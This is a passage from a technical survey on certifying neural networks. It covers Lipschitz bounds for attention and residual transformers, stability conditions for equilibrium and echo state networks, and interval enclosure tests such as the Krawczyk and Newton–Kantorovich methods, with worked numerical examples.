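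The other approach changes the layer. One way is to score tokens by their negative squared distance instead of their dot product. With this score, the tokens at R and −R in the example get very little weight when R is large, and the derivative never exceeds 1.65. Luo and colleagues note that the bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs but still depends on the length of the text. LipsFormer, a transformer design from 2023, uses cosine similarity for the scores. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides a token's vector by the spread of its entries and so has a very large derivative when the entries are nearly equal.

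Normalisation usually adds a small constant ε before taking the square root and dividing, which keeps its derivatives finite. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses this to compute, directly from the trained weights, a curvature constant for a part of a transformer that includes normalisation. In 1,200 random checks on small trained models, no estimated second derivative exceeded the bound. The paper presents the constant as proof that the remainder is quadratic, not as a sharp estimate of its size. With ε = 0.00001, the normalising factor alone can be as large as 316.

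*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a form of attention that divides the scores by the dimension instead of its square root. In the paper's norms, the bound is max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where q, k and v are the layer's queries, keys and values. The bound is therefore 1 if these all have norm 1, and it can be larger otherwise.

Even if every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the whole network can grow exponentially with depth. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so each one can double the bound. A transformer with 24 plain residual connections would have a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Designs with a small overall constant therefore give each block's output a small weight in the sum.

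*Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, reports no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. It describes the modified transformers as better suited to stabilising training than to certification. The attention certificates for GPT-2 in the previous section cover only individual heads and very small neighbourhoods, so they don't contradict the review.

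### How growth limits depth

Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, study how far a certificate can reach in a residual network when its blocks have no global Lipschitz constant. Each block replaces the state x with x + h · v(x), where h is a fixed step size. Two exponents describe v for large states:

‖v(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖^q + b, and ‖J_v(x)‖ ≤ ℓ₁R^s + ℓ₀ whenever ‖x‖ ≤ R.

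Here J_v is the Jacobian of v, and c, b, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are constants. The exponent q controls how fast the state can grow, and s controls how fast the Jacobian grows with the state.

The certified depth is the number of blocks for which both the state and the training gradients provably stay below N, the largest number the computer's format can represent. This depth changes sharply at q = 1. With h = 1 and a starting state of 2, the state doubles at each block if v(x) = x, and it overflows 32-bit floating point at block 127. If v(x) = x², the state grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, and overflows at block 7. Switching to 64-bit numbers adds about 900 blocks in the first case and only three in the second.

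The gradients set a second limit. Computing them during training multiplies the Jacobians of all the blocks, so the certificate bounds the product by the largest possible Jacobian norm raised to the power of the depth. If q = 1 and s is positive, that norm can grow exponentially with depth, and the logarithm of the bound then grows with the square of the depth. The table below gives the resulting rates for large N when s is positive.

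| Growth of v | Bound on the state | Certified depth grows like |
|---|---|---|
| q < 1 | polynomial in depth | log N / log log N |
| q = 1 | exponential | √(log N) |
| q > 1 | double exponential | log log N |

Attention without normalisation has q = 1 and s = 2. Its output is an average of values, so it grows only in proportion to the input, but its Jacobian grows with the square of the input's size, which matches the R² in the three-token example. Normalising the inputs to the queries and keys lowers s to 1. Normalising the whole input to each block, as many transformers do, lowers both exponents to 0. Multiplying v by a fixed small number changes the constants but not the exponents.

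Gu and colleagues report that training GPT-2 without normalisation diverged and that normalising the queries and keys prevented this. Limiting growth with q > 1 also stabilised Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Some stable designs with q = 1 outperformed fully normalised ones with q = 0, for example in forecasting, so the smallest exponents are not always best.

These certificates show that the network won't overflow, which is much weaker than showing that it is robust. The same product of Jacobian norms bounds the network's sensitivity to its input, but a bound just below the 32-bit limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸ would be useless in a margin check. With h = 1 and a Jacobian norm of at most 1 for v, the sensitivity bound doubles with each block and passes 100 at the seventh. If h is 1 divided by the depth, the bound stays below 2.72 at any depth.

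## Spectral-radius conditions for networks with feedback

In an equilibrium network, the hidden state feeds back into itself. Instead of computing one layer after another, the network solves

x = φ(Wx + Uu + b)

for the state x. Here u is the input, W holds the feedback weights, U the input weights and b the biases, and the activation φ acts on each coordinate. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, show that this form includes ordinary networks. If x stacks the values of all the layers, W has nonzero blocks only from earlier to later layers, and solving the equation is the usual forward pass.

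With feedback, the equilibrium equation may have several solutions or none. For a single unit, x = ReLU(2x − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1, while x = ReLU(2x + 1) has no solution. A certificate therefore has to prove that exactly one equilibrium exists and bound how far it moves.

### The linearised response of an equilibrium

Let x be an equilibrium for the input u, and let D be the slope matrix there. If the input changes by a small δu and the equilibrium by δx, then to first order

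δx = D(W δx + U δu).

Moving the terms with δx to the left gives (I − DW) δx = DU δu. If I − DW is invertible, the linearised response is

δx = (I − DW)⁻¹ DU δu.

The inverse is also the sum of a series, named after Carl Neumann:

(I − DW)⁻¹ = I + DW + (DW)² + (DW)³ + …

Each further term in the series is the effect of the input change after one more pass around the feedback loop. Multiplying the sum up to (DW)ᵏ by I − DW gives I − (DW)ᵏ⁺¹, so the series converges exactly when the powers of DW shrink to zero. This happens when the spectral radius ρ(DW), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is below 1. For one unit with slope 1 and W = 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

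The condition ρ(DW) < 1 also makes the equilibrium locally stable. If x starts close enough to the equilibrium and we repeatedly replace it with φ(Wx + Uu + b), it converges to the equilibrium. The condition doesn't determine how close x must start.

The linearised response can exist even if the series diverges. The only solution of x = ReLU(3 − 2x) is x = 1, and its response to the input is 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3. But the series 1 − 2 + 4 − … diverges, and the iteration does not converge either. Starting from 1.1, it gives 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6, and then alternates between 0 and 3.

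### A small spectral radius with a large gain

A spectral radius well below 1 doesn't imply that the equilibrium is insensitive. Let W have rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), and let both units be ReLUs that are on, so that D is the identity. Both eigenvalues are 0.5. If W were symmetric, the response could then be at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 times the input change. But here

(I − W)⁻¹ has rows (2, 40) and (0, 2).

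With U equal to the identity, a change of 0.01 in the second input moves the first unit by 0.4.

The entry of 40 is the sum of the upper right entries of the terms in the Neumann series, which are 10, 10, 7.5 and 5 for W, W², W³ and W⁴. These entries eventually shrink by about half at each step, the rate set by the eigenvalues, but only after their sum has grown large. Replacing the 10 in W with 1,000 would raise the entry of 40 to 4,000 and leave the spectral radius at 0.5. This effect is called non-normal amplification because it cannot occur in normal matrices (those that commute with their transpose), whose spectral norm equals their spectral radius.

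### Other states of the same network

The spectral radius at one equilibrium also proves nothing about other states, where the slopes may differ. Let W have rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1.2). Its eigenvalues are complex, with absolute value √0.2 (about 0.45). The first unit amplifies itself by a factor of 1.5 at each step, which the second unit counteracts. If the second unit switches off, only the amplification remains, and DW has the eigenvalue 1.5.

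With ReLU units and a total constant input of (−0.5, −2.8), this network has three equilibria.

- At (5, 1), both units are on and ρ(DW) is 0.45, so the equilibrium is locally stable.
- At (1, 0), the second unit is off and ρ(DW) is 1.5, so the iteration moves away from almost any nearby state.
- At (0, 0), both units are off and ρ(DW) is 0.

For the same input, the iteration can settle at either (5, 1) or (0, 0). A certifier that examined only (5, 1) would find a convergent series and a moderate gain, but would miss the other equilibrium. At (1, 0), the linearised response of the first unit to its own input is 1 / (1 − 1.5) = −2, so raising the input lowers the unit's equilibrium value. The series 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + … diverges and does not show this decrease.

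### Echo state networks

Researchers have often made this mistake with echo state networks. These networks process a sequence of inputs with the update

xₖ₊₁ = tanh(Wxₖ + Uuₖ₊₁),

where W is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the connections from the state to the output. This works only if the network gradually forgets its initial state, so that the inputs alone determine the later states. The name for this is the echo state property. A common recipe is to scale W until ρ(W) is below 1.

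Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, prove that ρ(W) < 1 does not guarantee the echo state property. With zero input, the origin is an equilibrium where every tanh has slope 1, so ρ(W) < 1 proves only that the origin is locally stable. Their counterexample is the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1), which has spectral radius 0.977 but, with zero input, two further stable equilibria at about (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438). The network's starting state determines which of the three it reaches.

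The mechanism is the same as in the ReLU example. Near the origin, the first unit is about 10 times the second, so its feedback weight of −0.012 reduces the second unit's self-amplification from 1.1 to about 0.98. But because tanh cannot exceed 1, the first unit's feedback stays at about −0.012 once that unit saturates, while the second unit keeps growing until its own tanh flattens.

Yildiz and colleagues show that the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether a network with zero input has equilibria away from the origin. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (−0.05, 1.1) has the same eigenvalues as the one with rows (0, 10) and (−0.01, 1.1), and both have spectral radius 1, but only the second has such equilibria. In another example, with four units and spectral radius 0.955, the state approaches a repeating cycle instead of settling.

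A spectral radius below 1 is not necessary for convergence either. The one-unit network xₖ₊₁ = tanh(2xₖ + 1) has a spectral radius of 2, but every starting state converges to about 0.995. The constant input of 1 pushes the unit into the flat part of tanh, where the slope is only about 0.01.

Violations seem to be rare in large random networks. Linsker and Grinstein (2006), in *Learning and Representation Capabilities of Echo State Networks*, scaled thousands of random matrices to a spectral radius of 0.99 and tested those that a stricter norm condition could not certify. A small fraction lacked the echo state property, and the fraction tended to fall as the networks grew. The recipe is therefore a reasonable starting point for a designer, but it cannot serve as a certificate.

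Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025), in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, still write that ρ(W) < 1 enforces contraction, although they later concede that the rule lacks a universal proof. They say it can be proved for tanh networks with n units and a spectral radius below 1/√n, but this is also wrong. The matrix with rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1.2) has a spectral radius of 0.45, which is below 1/√2. A constant input of (−2, −10) holds the second tanh unit at almost exactly −1. The first unit then follows x₁ ← tanh(1.5x₁), which settles near 0.86 or −0.86, depending on the initial state.

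### The condition ρ(|W|) < 1

A global certificate needs a condition that covers every slope matrix. The simplest is that |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries, has a spectral radius below 1. El Ghaoui and colleagues introduced this condition for equilibrium networks, and *Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the proof step by step. The proof uses only one property of φ, that no coordinate of its output changes by more than the corresponding coordinate of its input. ReLU and tanh both have this property.

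Fix the input and iterate x ← φ(Wx + Uu + b). If two states differ by Δ, then after one step they differ by at most |W||Δ|, where the inequality holds for each coordinate separately. Successive iterates therefore satisfy

|xₖ₊₁ − xₖ| ≤ |W|ᵏ |x₁ − x₀|.

Since ρ(|W|) < 1, the sum I + |W| + |W|² + … converges to (I − |W|)⁻¹. The distances between successive iterates therefore have a finite sum, so the iterates converge, and by continuity their limit is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique because the entrywise absolute difference between any two equilibria is at most |W|ᵏ times itself for every k, and |W|ᵏ tends to zero as k grows.

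The same inequality bounds the response. If x and x′ are the equilibria for the inputs u and u′, then

|x − x′| ≤ |W||x − x′| + |U||u − u′|.

Moving the first term on the right to the left and multiplying by (I − |W|)⁻¹, which has no negative entries, gives

|x − x′| ≤ (I − |W|)⁻¹ |U| |u − u′|.

This bound holds for changes of any size, because the proof never linearises φ. It also limits every linearised response, because the entries of D are at most 1, so the absolute value of each entry of (DW)ᵏ is at most the corresponding entry of |W|ᵏ.

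Take W with rows (0.3, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.1), and let U be the identity. The eigenvalues of |W| are 0.5 and −0.1, so ρ(|W|) = 0.5 and the network has exactly one equilibrium for every input. The matrix in the bound is

(I − |W|)⁻¹, with rows (1.64, 0.73) and (0.36, 1.27).

If each input changes by at most 0.1, the first unit changes by at most 0.1 × (1.64 + 0.73), or 0.236, and the second by at most 0.164. When both ReLU units stay on, they can change by at most 0.183 and 0.127. Both bounds are about 29 per cent too high because the calculation drops the minus sign in W.

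The condition alone doesn't guarantee a small gain. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has no negative entries, so ρ(|W|) is also 0.5. But the response bound contains the entry of 40, so the certificate accounts for the amplification.

For a feed-forward network, |W| has only zero eigenvalues, so the Neumann series stops after finitely many terms. For the three-layer network of the first section, the series bounds the output change, coordinate by coordinate, by |W₃||W₂||W₁| times the input change.

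Training can enforce the condition by keeping the sum of absolute values in each row of W below 1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, do this for equilibrium networks that control a physical system. The condition guarantees that the controller has a unique output for each measurement and a known Lipschitz bound. It doesn't guarantee that the controlled system is stable, so they test stability separately with a matrix inequality after training.

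### Contraction in weighted norms

The row-sum condition can fail even when ρ(|W|) < 1, but rescaling the coordinates can make it hold. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has ρ(|W|) = 0.5 but a largest row sum of 10.5. If we measure the state by the larger of |x₁| and 100|x₂|, the entry of 10 becomes 0.1 and the largest row sum becomes 0.6. The iteration is then a contraction in this weighted norm, meaning that each step brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor.

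El Ghaoui and colleagues use a classical formula in which the spectral radius of |W| equals the infimum of its largest row sum over all positive scalings of the units. So ρ(|W|) < 1 exactly when some scaling brings every row sum below 1, which means that |W| has norm below 1 in some weighted maximum norm. Rescaling ReLU units does not change what the network can compute, so a training method that keeps the unweighted row sums below 1 can still represent every function computed by a ReLU network with ρ(|W|) < 1.

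The weights are also why a contraction can have a large gain. In the example's weighted norm, a change of 0.01 in the second unit has length 1, the same as a change of 1 in the first. A certificate in this norm can therefore allow a much larger unweighted change than its contraction factor suggests.

Weighted Euclidean norms admit more matrices. Suppose there is a diagonal matrix P with positive entries such that P − WᵀPW has only positive eigenvalues. Let z be the difference between two states that receive the same input. After one step it becomes DWz for some diagonal D with entries between 0 and 1, and its weighted squared length is

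Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ² (Wz)ᵢ² ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ (Wz)ᵢ² < zᵀPz.

The distance therefore shrinks for every possible slope matrix, even when the input changes over time. Yildiz and colleagues prove the echo state property under this condition and show that the condition is equivalent to an earlier one, that some rescaling of the units brings the spectral norm of W below 1. They list several classes of matrices that satisfy it, including all matrices with ρ(|W|) < 1 and all symmetric or triangular matrices with ρ(W) < 1. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.6) also satisfies this condition, since its spectral norm is 0.85, although its ρ(|W|) is 1.2.

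A matrix P that shows the energy decreases for every matrix DW is called a common Lyapunov matrix, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who proved stability with energy-like functions that fall over time. If P is diagonal, reducing a slope from 1 never increases the energy, so testing D = I covers every other D. A P with off-diagonal entries can certify still more networks, but it is harder to check. Reducing a slope may then increase the energy, so a certifier has to test every D whose entries are 0 or 1, which makes 2ⁿ matrices for n units. Slopes in between need no separate test because the energy after one step is a convex function of D.

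### Monotone-operator conditions

A single unit with W = −2 satisfies none of the contraction conditions so far, because its iteration can fail to converge. But x = ReLU(u − 2x) has exactly one solution for every u, and its sensitivity is at most 1/3. Monotone-operator conditions cover such cases because they apply to the equation itself rather than the iteration used to solve it.

*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) requires that

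vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for all vectors v

and some m > 0. LipSDP's slope inequality, by which a unit's output changes in the same direction as its input and by at most as much, shows why this is enough. Let Δx be the change in the equilibrium and Δu the change in the network's input. The inputs to the units then change by WΔx + UΔu, and adding the inequalities for all units gives

Δxᵀ(WΔx + UΔu − Δx) ≥ 0.

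By assumption, Δxᵀ(I − W)Δx is at least m‖Δx‖². It follows that m‖Δx‖² ≤ ΔxᵀUΔu, and therefore

‖Δx‖ ≤ (‖U‖ / m) · ‖Δu‖.

Setting Δu = 0 proves that the same input cannot have two equilibria. For W = −2 and U = 1, we can take m = 3, and the bound is exactly 1/3.

For ReLU, one way to prove that an equilibrium exists is to damp the iteration:

x ← ReLU((1 − α)x + α(Wx + Uu + b)).

The damped update x ← (1 − α)x + αf(x), where f is the original update, has the same equilibria as f for every α between 0 and 1, and it is a contraction if α is small enough. For W = −2 and u = 3, choosing α = 1/3 takes the state from 1.1 to the equilibrium at 1 in one step.

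Training can build the condition into the weights. For any square matrices A and B,

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

satisfies it, and every W that satisfies it has this form. The part B − Bᵀ can be as large as training makes it, because vᵀ(B − Bᵀ)v is always zero.

The bound ‖U‖ / m is quick to compute but may be loose. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) describes each ReLU with polynomial constraints and relaxes the resulting problem to a semidefinite program. On MNIST networks, these programs certified robustness better than an earlier closed-form bound of the same kind. They also work for norms other than the Euclidean norm.

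The condition covers more networks if each unit's inequality has its own positive multiplier, as in LipSDP. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, the condition becomes that Λ(I − W) + (I − W)ᵀΛ has only positive eigenvalues. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) uses weighted inner products to do this. The multipliers must not couple different units, for the same reason that the variant of LipSDP that coupled them failed.

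Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, derive a related condition for the maximum norm. For some positive weights η, it requires every row i to satisfy

Wᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} |Wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ / ηᵢ < 1.

This condition differs from the weighted row-sum condition only in keeping the sign of the diagonal entry, so a unit that inhibits itself makes it easier to satisfy. The proof again uses damping, which adds 1 − α to each diagonal entry of the iteration's Jacobian, so a negative Wᵢᵢ reduces the row sum. If μ is the largest left-hand side, or 0 if they are all negative, the equilibrium moves by at most ‖U‖ / (1 − μ) times the input change, with the state measured in the weighted norm. Jafarpour and colleagues report better image classification with this condition than with the row-sum or the unweighted monotone condition.

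The condition also makes it possible to compute a box of states for a box of inputs. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) does this with a network of twice as many units, which solves for the lower and upper ends of the box together. Each lower end depends on other lower ends through positive weights and on upper ends through negative weights between units. A unit that is off for all the inputs has the interval [0, 0], so it passes on no uncertainty. A global Lipschitz constant cannot take this into account. On an MNIST network, this method certified more images than Lipschitz bounds or ordinary interval propagation.

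### What each condition admits

The next table applies the conditions to the examples in this section and to a new matrix in the fifth row. For the conditions with weights, "yes" means that suitable weights exist.

| Rows of W | ρ(\|W\|) < 1 | Diagonal Lyapunov matrix P | Maximum norm, signed diagonal | Monotone, no weights | Monotone, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4), (0.2, 0.1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
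| (0.5, 10), (0, 0.5) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (0.6, −0.6), (0.6, 0.6) | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| −2 (one unit) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.9, −1.2), (1, −0.9) | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| (1.5, −2), (1, −1.2) | no | no | no | no | no |
| (0, 10), (−0.012, 1.1) | no | no | no | no | no |

Only the unweighted row-sum condition is stricter than ρ(|W|) < 1. Every matrix that satisfies ρ(|W|) < 1 also has a diagonal Lyapunov matrix and satisfies the signed maximum-norm condition. Neither of these two properties implies the other, as the third and fourth rows show, but each implies the weighted monotone condition. The unweighted monotone condition doesn't fit into this order, because the second matrix fails it but satisfies all the others.

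The last two matrices have to fail because each has a diagonal entry above 1. If an input silences the other unit, the remaining unit amplifies itself too much and has several equilibria for some inputs.

For ReLU networks, the theory of linear complementarity problems also gives an exact criterion. The equation has exactly one solution for every input to the units if and only if, for every nonempty subset of the units, the submatrix of I − W with the corresponding rows and columns has a positive determinant. With two units, this is equivalent to the weighted monotone condition. With three or more, the exact criterion can admit more networks, but it requires checking 2ⁿ − 1 determinants for n units.

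A condition that admits more matrices may prove less. The conditions in the first two columns guarantee that the original iteration converges from any starting state, even while the input changes. The other three guarantee only that each fixed input has one equilibrium with bounded sensitivity, and finding that equilibrium may require damping. All five conditions cover every state the network could reach. A later section describes tests that need to hold only on a region.

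### Products of different Jacobians

When the input changes over time, the slopes change too, and the effect of a small change in the initial state is a product of different Jacobians:

DₖW · … · D₂W · D₁W.

This product can grow even if every factor has a spectral radius below 1. For example, the matrix W with rows (0.9, −1.2) and (1, −0.9) satisfies the monotone condition, and ρ(DW) is at most 0.9 for every slope matrix D. But if the inputs alternately switch off the first unit and then the second, a change of (1, 0) in the state becomes (0, 1) after one step and (−1.2, 0) after two.

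A ReLU network can produce exactly this product. If it starts in the state (1, 0) and its input alternates between (−5, 1) and (3.4, −5), its state alternates between (0, 2) and (1, 0). If it starts at (1.01, 0) instead, the difference of 0.01 becomes −0.012 after two steps and 0.0144 after four, and it keeps growing in magnitude until a unit switches at different times in the two runs. So the effect of the initial state doesn't die out, even though each constant input has exactly one equilibrium, which is locally stable.

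The joint spectral radius measures the fastest growth that any sequence of factors can produce. For a bounded set of matrices, it is the limit, as k grows, of

(the largest norm of any product of k matrices from the set)^(1/k).

If the set contains only one matrix, this is the ordinary spectral radius. For the set of all matrices DW in the example, it is at least √1.2, or about 1.095, because two steps can multiply a change by 1.2.

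If the joint spectral radius of all the matrices DW is below 1, any two trajectories with the same inputs converge towards each other. The ordinary spectral radius at one state is only a lower bound on the joint spectral radius. The joint spectral radius is below 1 exactly when there is a single norm in which every matrix in the set contracts by at least a fixed factor. Finding a weighted norm or a common Lyapunov matrix therefore proves an upper bound on it.

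We can leave slopes strictly between 0 and 1 out of the definition, because including them doesn't change the value. That still leaves 2ⁿ matrices and infinitely many products. A small joint spectral radius doesn't imply a small gain, since the network whose response has the entry of 40 has a joint spectral radius of only 0.5.

### A joint spectral radius for nonlinear maps

*Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco, 2025) defines a similar quantity for the layers rather than their Jacobians. Its definition differs only in using the largest output that a composition of k layers can produce from an input of length at most 1, instead of the norm of a matrix product.

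This number is informative only if growth from the unit ball determines growth from larger states. Deidda and colleagues therefore require the maps to be subhomogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a factor λ ≥ 1 multiplies the output by at most λ. A ReLU layer with nonnegative weights and biases has this property on states without negative entries. They prove that a bounded family of subhomogeneous maps, applied in any order, drives every state to zero at a geometric rate if and only if the family's nonlinear joint spectral radius is below 1.

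Comparing two trajectories uses the further assumption that the maps preserve order, meaning that increasing an input coordinate never lowers an output coordinate. With this assumption added, the maps can't increase the distance between positive states in the Thompson metric, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any coordinate differs. For example, the distance between (1, 2) and (3, 2) is log 3. The growth of the whole system then also limits how fast two trajectories can separate, which isn't true of nonlinear systems in general.

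Nonnegative weights rule out the cancellation between units that caused the earlier failures. If a single weight matrix has no negative entries, W equals |W|, so the simple test ρ(W) < 1 is already sound. The nonlinear joint spectral radius is more useful when the layers differ or the activations saturate. It measures decay to zero, so it isn't a general test for a unique equilibrium. For example, the map x ← 0.5x + 1 brings all states to the equilibrium at 2, but its nonlinear joint spectral radius is 1 because the state never decays to zero.

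## Enclosure tests for equilibria and contraction over a region

A network that fails the previous section's conditions on the weights may still behave predictably in the part of the state space where it operates. A certifier can prove this for a box of states by using only the slopes that occur inside the box.

### One unit with a weight of 2

The unit x = tanh(2x + u) fails all the conditions on the weights, and it does have three equilibria when u = 0, at 0 and about ±0.9575.

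Suppose |u| ≤ 0.05 and x lies in [0.9, 1]. Then 2x + u lies between 1.75 and 2.05, and its tanh lies between 0.941 and 0.968. The update x ← tanh(2x + u) therefore maps [0.9, 1] into itself. The slope of tanh on this range is at most 1 − tanh²(1.75), or 0.1138, so the slope of the update with respect to x is at most twice that, which is below 0.23. For each fixed u, every step reduces the distance between any two states in the interval to less than a quarter of its previous value, so the interval contains exactly one equilibrium.

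If d is the slope of tanh at the equilibrium, the linearised response to u is d / (1 − 2d). This grows with d, and d is at most 0.1138, so the response is at most 0.1138 / (1 − 0.2276), which is below 0.148. As u goes from −0.05 to 0.05, the equilibrium can therefore move by at most 0.0148, and it actually moves by 0.010. The equilibrium must lie in the smaller interval [0.941, 0.968], and repeating the calculation there lowers the sensitivity bound to 0.121.

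A small slope alone does not prove that an interval contains an equilibrium. On [0.99, 1] the slope is even smaller, but the update sends every state in that interval below 0.97, so none of them is an equilibrium.

### The Krawczyk test

At the equilibrium near 0, the slope of the update is about 2, so the iteration moves away and the argument above fails. The Krawczyk test can still certify this equilibrium, because it replaces the update with an approximate Newton step. It treats an equilibrium as a zero of

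F(x) = x − φ(Wx + Uu + b),

whose Jacobian is I − DW. The certifier supplies an approximate solution x₀, a box X around it, an approximate inverse Y of the Jacobian at x₀, and an interval matrix [J] that contains the Jacobian at every state in X. Interval propagation of the slopes provides [J]. The certifier then computes

K(X) = x₀ − Y F(x₀) + (I − Y[J])(X − x₀)

and checks whether K(X) lies in the interior of X. If it does, F has exactly one zero in X, and that zero lies in K(X).

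The proof uses the map T(x) = x − Y F(x). For any x in X, F(x) − F(x₀) equals J(x − x₀), where J is the average Jacobian on the segment from x₀ to x. An interval matrix is convex, so [J] contains this average, and T(x) lies in K(X). T therefore maps the box into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a box to itself has a fixed point, so Y F(x) = 0 for some x in X.

It remains to show that Y and every J in [J] are invertible. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) derives this from the same inclusion. For each J, the map

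d ↦ −Y F(x₀) + (I − YJ)d

sends the box X − x₀ into its own interior, so it has a fixed point there. If YJ were singular, there would be a nonzero vector v with YJv = 0, and adding any multiple of v to the fixed point would give another fixed point. Some of these would lie on the boundary of the box, which is impossible because the map sends every point of the box into the interior. So YJ is invertible, and Y F(x) = 0 implies F(x) = 0. Two zeros x and y in X would satisfy J(x − y) = 0 for some J in [J], so they must be equal.

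The proof works for any matrix Y, so a poor approximate inverse can make the test fail but cannot make it certify something false.

The test succeeds for the equilibrium near 0 when |u| ≤ 0.05, using x₀ = 0, X = [−0.1, 0.1] and Y = −1. F(0) lies within 0.05 of zero, and the Jacobian 1 − 2d lies between −1 and −0.88, so I − Y[J] is [0, 0.12]. K(X) is therefore contained in [−0.062, 0.062], which lies inside X.

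According to *Certified algebraic curve projections by path tracking* (2025), Krawczyk introduced the operator to narrow down the location of a solution, Moore showed that it can prove that a solution exists, and Rump extended it to prove that the solution is unique.

### The sensitivity of an enclosed equilibrium

The test also yields a bound on the inverse Jacobian. Let q be the largest norm of I − YJ over all J in [J]. If q < 1, the Neumann series gives

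‖J⁻¹‖ ≤ ‖Y‖ / (1 − q).

When x₀ is the midpoint of the box, a successful Krawczyk test implies q < 1 in the maximum norm weighted by the box's half-widths. For the equilibrium near 0, the bound is 1 / (1 − 0.12), or about 1.14. Since the slope d is at most 1, the same number also bounds the sensitivity to u. The true response at u = 0 is −1, so the equilibrium moves in the opposite direction to the input.

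A certifier can cover a range of inputs with one test by enclosing F(x₀) and the Jacobian for all of them. *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems* (2026) does this for an interval of parameter values in a proof about chaotic systems, then encloses the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the parameter. For an equilibrium network, the certifier would similarly evaluate the response (I − DW)⁻¹DU with intervals for the slopes. If the set of inputs is convex, the largest norm in the resulting enclosure is a Lipschitz constant for the equilibrium in the box.

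The ReLU network with three equilibria from the previous section, whose W has rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1.2), shows this in two dimensions. The box X is [4.6, 5.4] × [0.6, 1.4], centred on the equilibrium (5, 1), and each unit's input can vary by up to 0.05. Both units stay on everywhere in the box, so the Jacobian is exactly I − W. If Y is the inverse of this matrix, with rows (2.44, −2.22) and (1.11, −0.56), then I − Y[J] is zero. K(X) therefore extends only 0.233 and 0.083 from the centre in the two coordinates, and the test succeeds. This proves that the box contains exactly one equilibrium for each such input, and that Y is the exact response of that equilibrium to changes in the input. The other two equilibria, at (1, 0) and (0, 0), are outside the box.

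### The Newton–Kantorovich test

The Newton–Kantorovich test, also called the radii polynomial method, replaces the Jacobian enclosure with the Jacobian at x₀ and a bound on how fast it changes. Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, state it in a general form that also covers differential equations. For a finite network it needs three numbers:

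- η, with ‖Y F(x₀)‖ ≤ η
- z, with ‖I − Y F′(x₀)‖ ≤ z
- κ, with ‖Y(F′(x) − F′(x₀))‖ ≤ κr whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r

If, for some positive r,

κr² − (1 − z)r + η < 0,

then F has exactly one zero within distance r of x₀. The reason is that T moves x₀ by at most η and has a Jacobian of norm at most z + κr on the ball. No point of the ball can therefore end up further than η + (z + κr)r from x₀. The inequality makes this less than r and also implies z + κr < 1, so T is a contraction of the ball into itself. The inverse Jacobian on the ball is at most ‖Y‖ / (1 − z − κr).

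For the tanh unit with u = 0, let x₀ = 0.96 and Y = 1.2. Then η = 0.0025, z = 0.003 and κ = 3.7 are valid. The inequality holds for r between about 0.0026 and 0.266, so there is an equilibrium within 0.0026 of 0.96 and no other within 0.266. At r = 0.0026, the bound on the inverse Jacobian is 1.22, and the true value at the equilibrium is 1.20.

The number κ can be computed from a Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, as in the remainder bounds. The Jacobian of a ReLU network has no such constant on a region where a unit may switch, but the Krawczyk test can still use an interval of slopes there. *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies a simpler version of the test to an equilibrium of a three-variable system. It bounds ‖I − Y F′(x)‖ by a number q over a ball of fixed radius. If η / (1 − q) is smaller than the radius, the equilibrium lies within η / (1 − q) of x₀.

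### What an inconclusive result means

*Complete mathematical characterization of two simple toggle-switch biological systems* (2023) also uses the Krawczyk operator to rule out solutions. Every zero in X also lies in K(X), so if K(X) and X are disjoint, X contains no zeros. If they overlap but K(X) is not inside X, the test is inconclusive, and X may contain no zeros, one or several.

The box [0.6, 1] contains one equilibrium of the tanh unit for u = 0. With x₀ = 0.8 and Y = 1.43, K(X) is about [0.886, 1.063], which extends beyond the box, so the test is inconclusive. But any equilibrium in the box must lie in the overlap [0.886, 1]. A second test on that interval succeeds, because it gives about [0.955, 0.961], which lies inside the interval. The test cannot succeed on [−1, 1] for any Y, because that box contains three equilibria.

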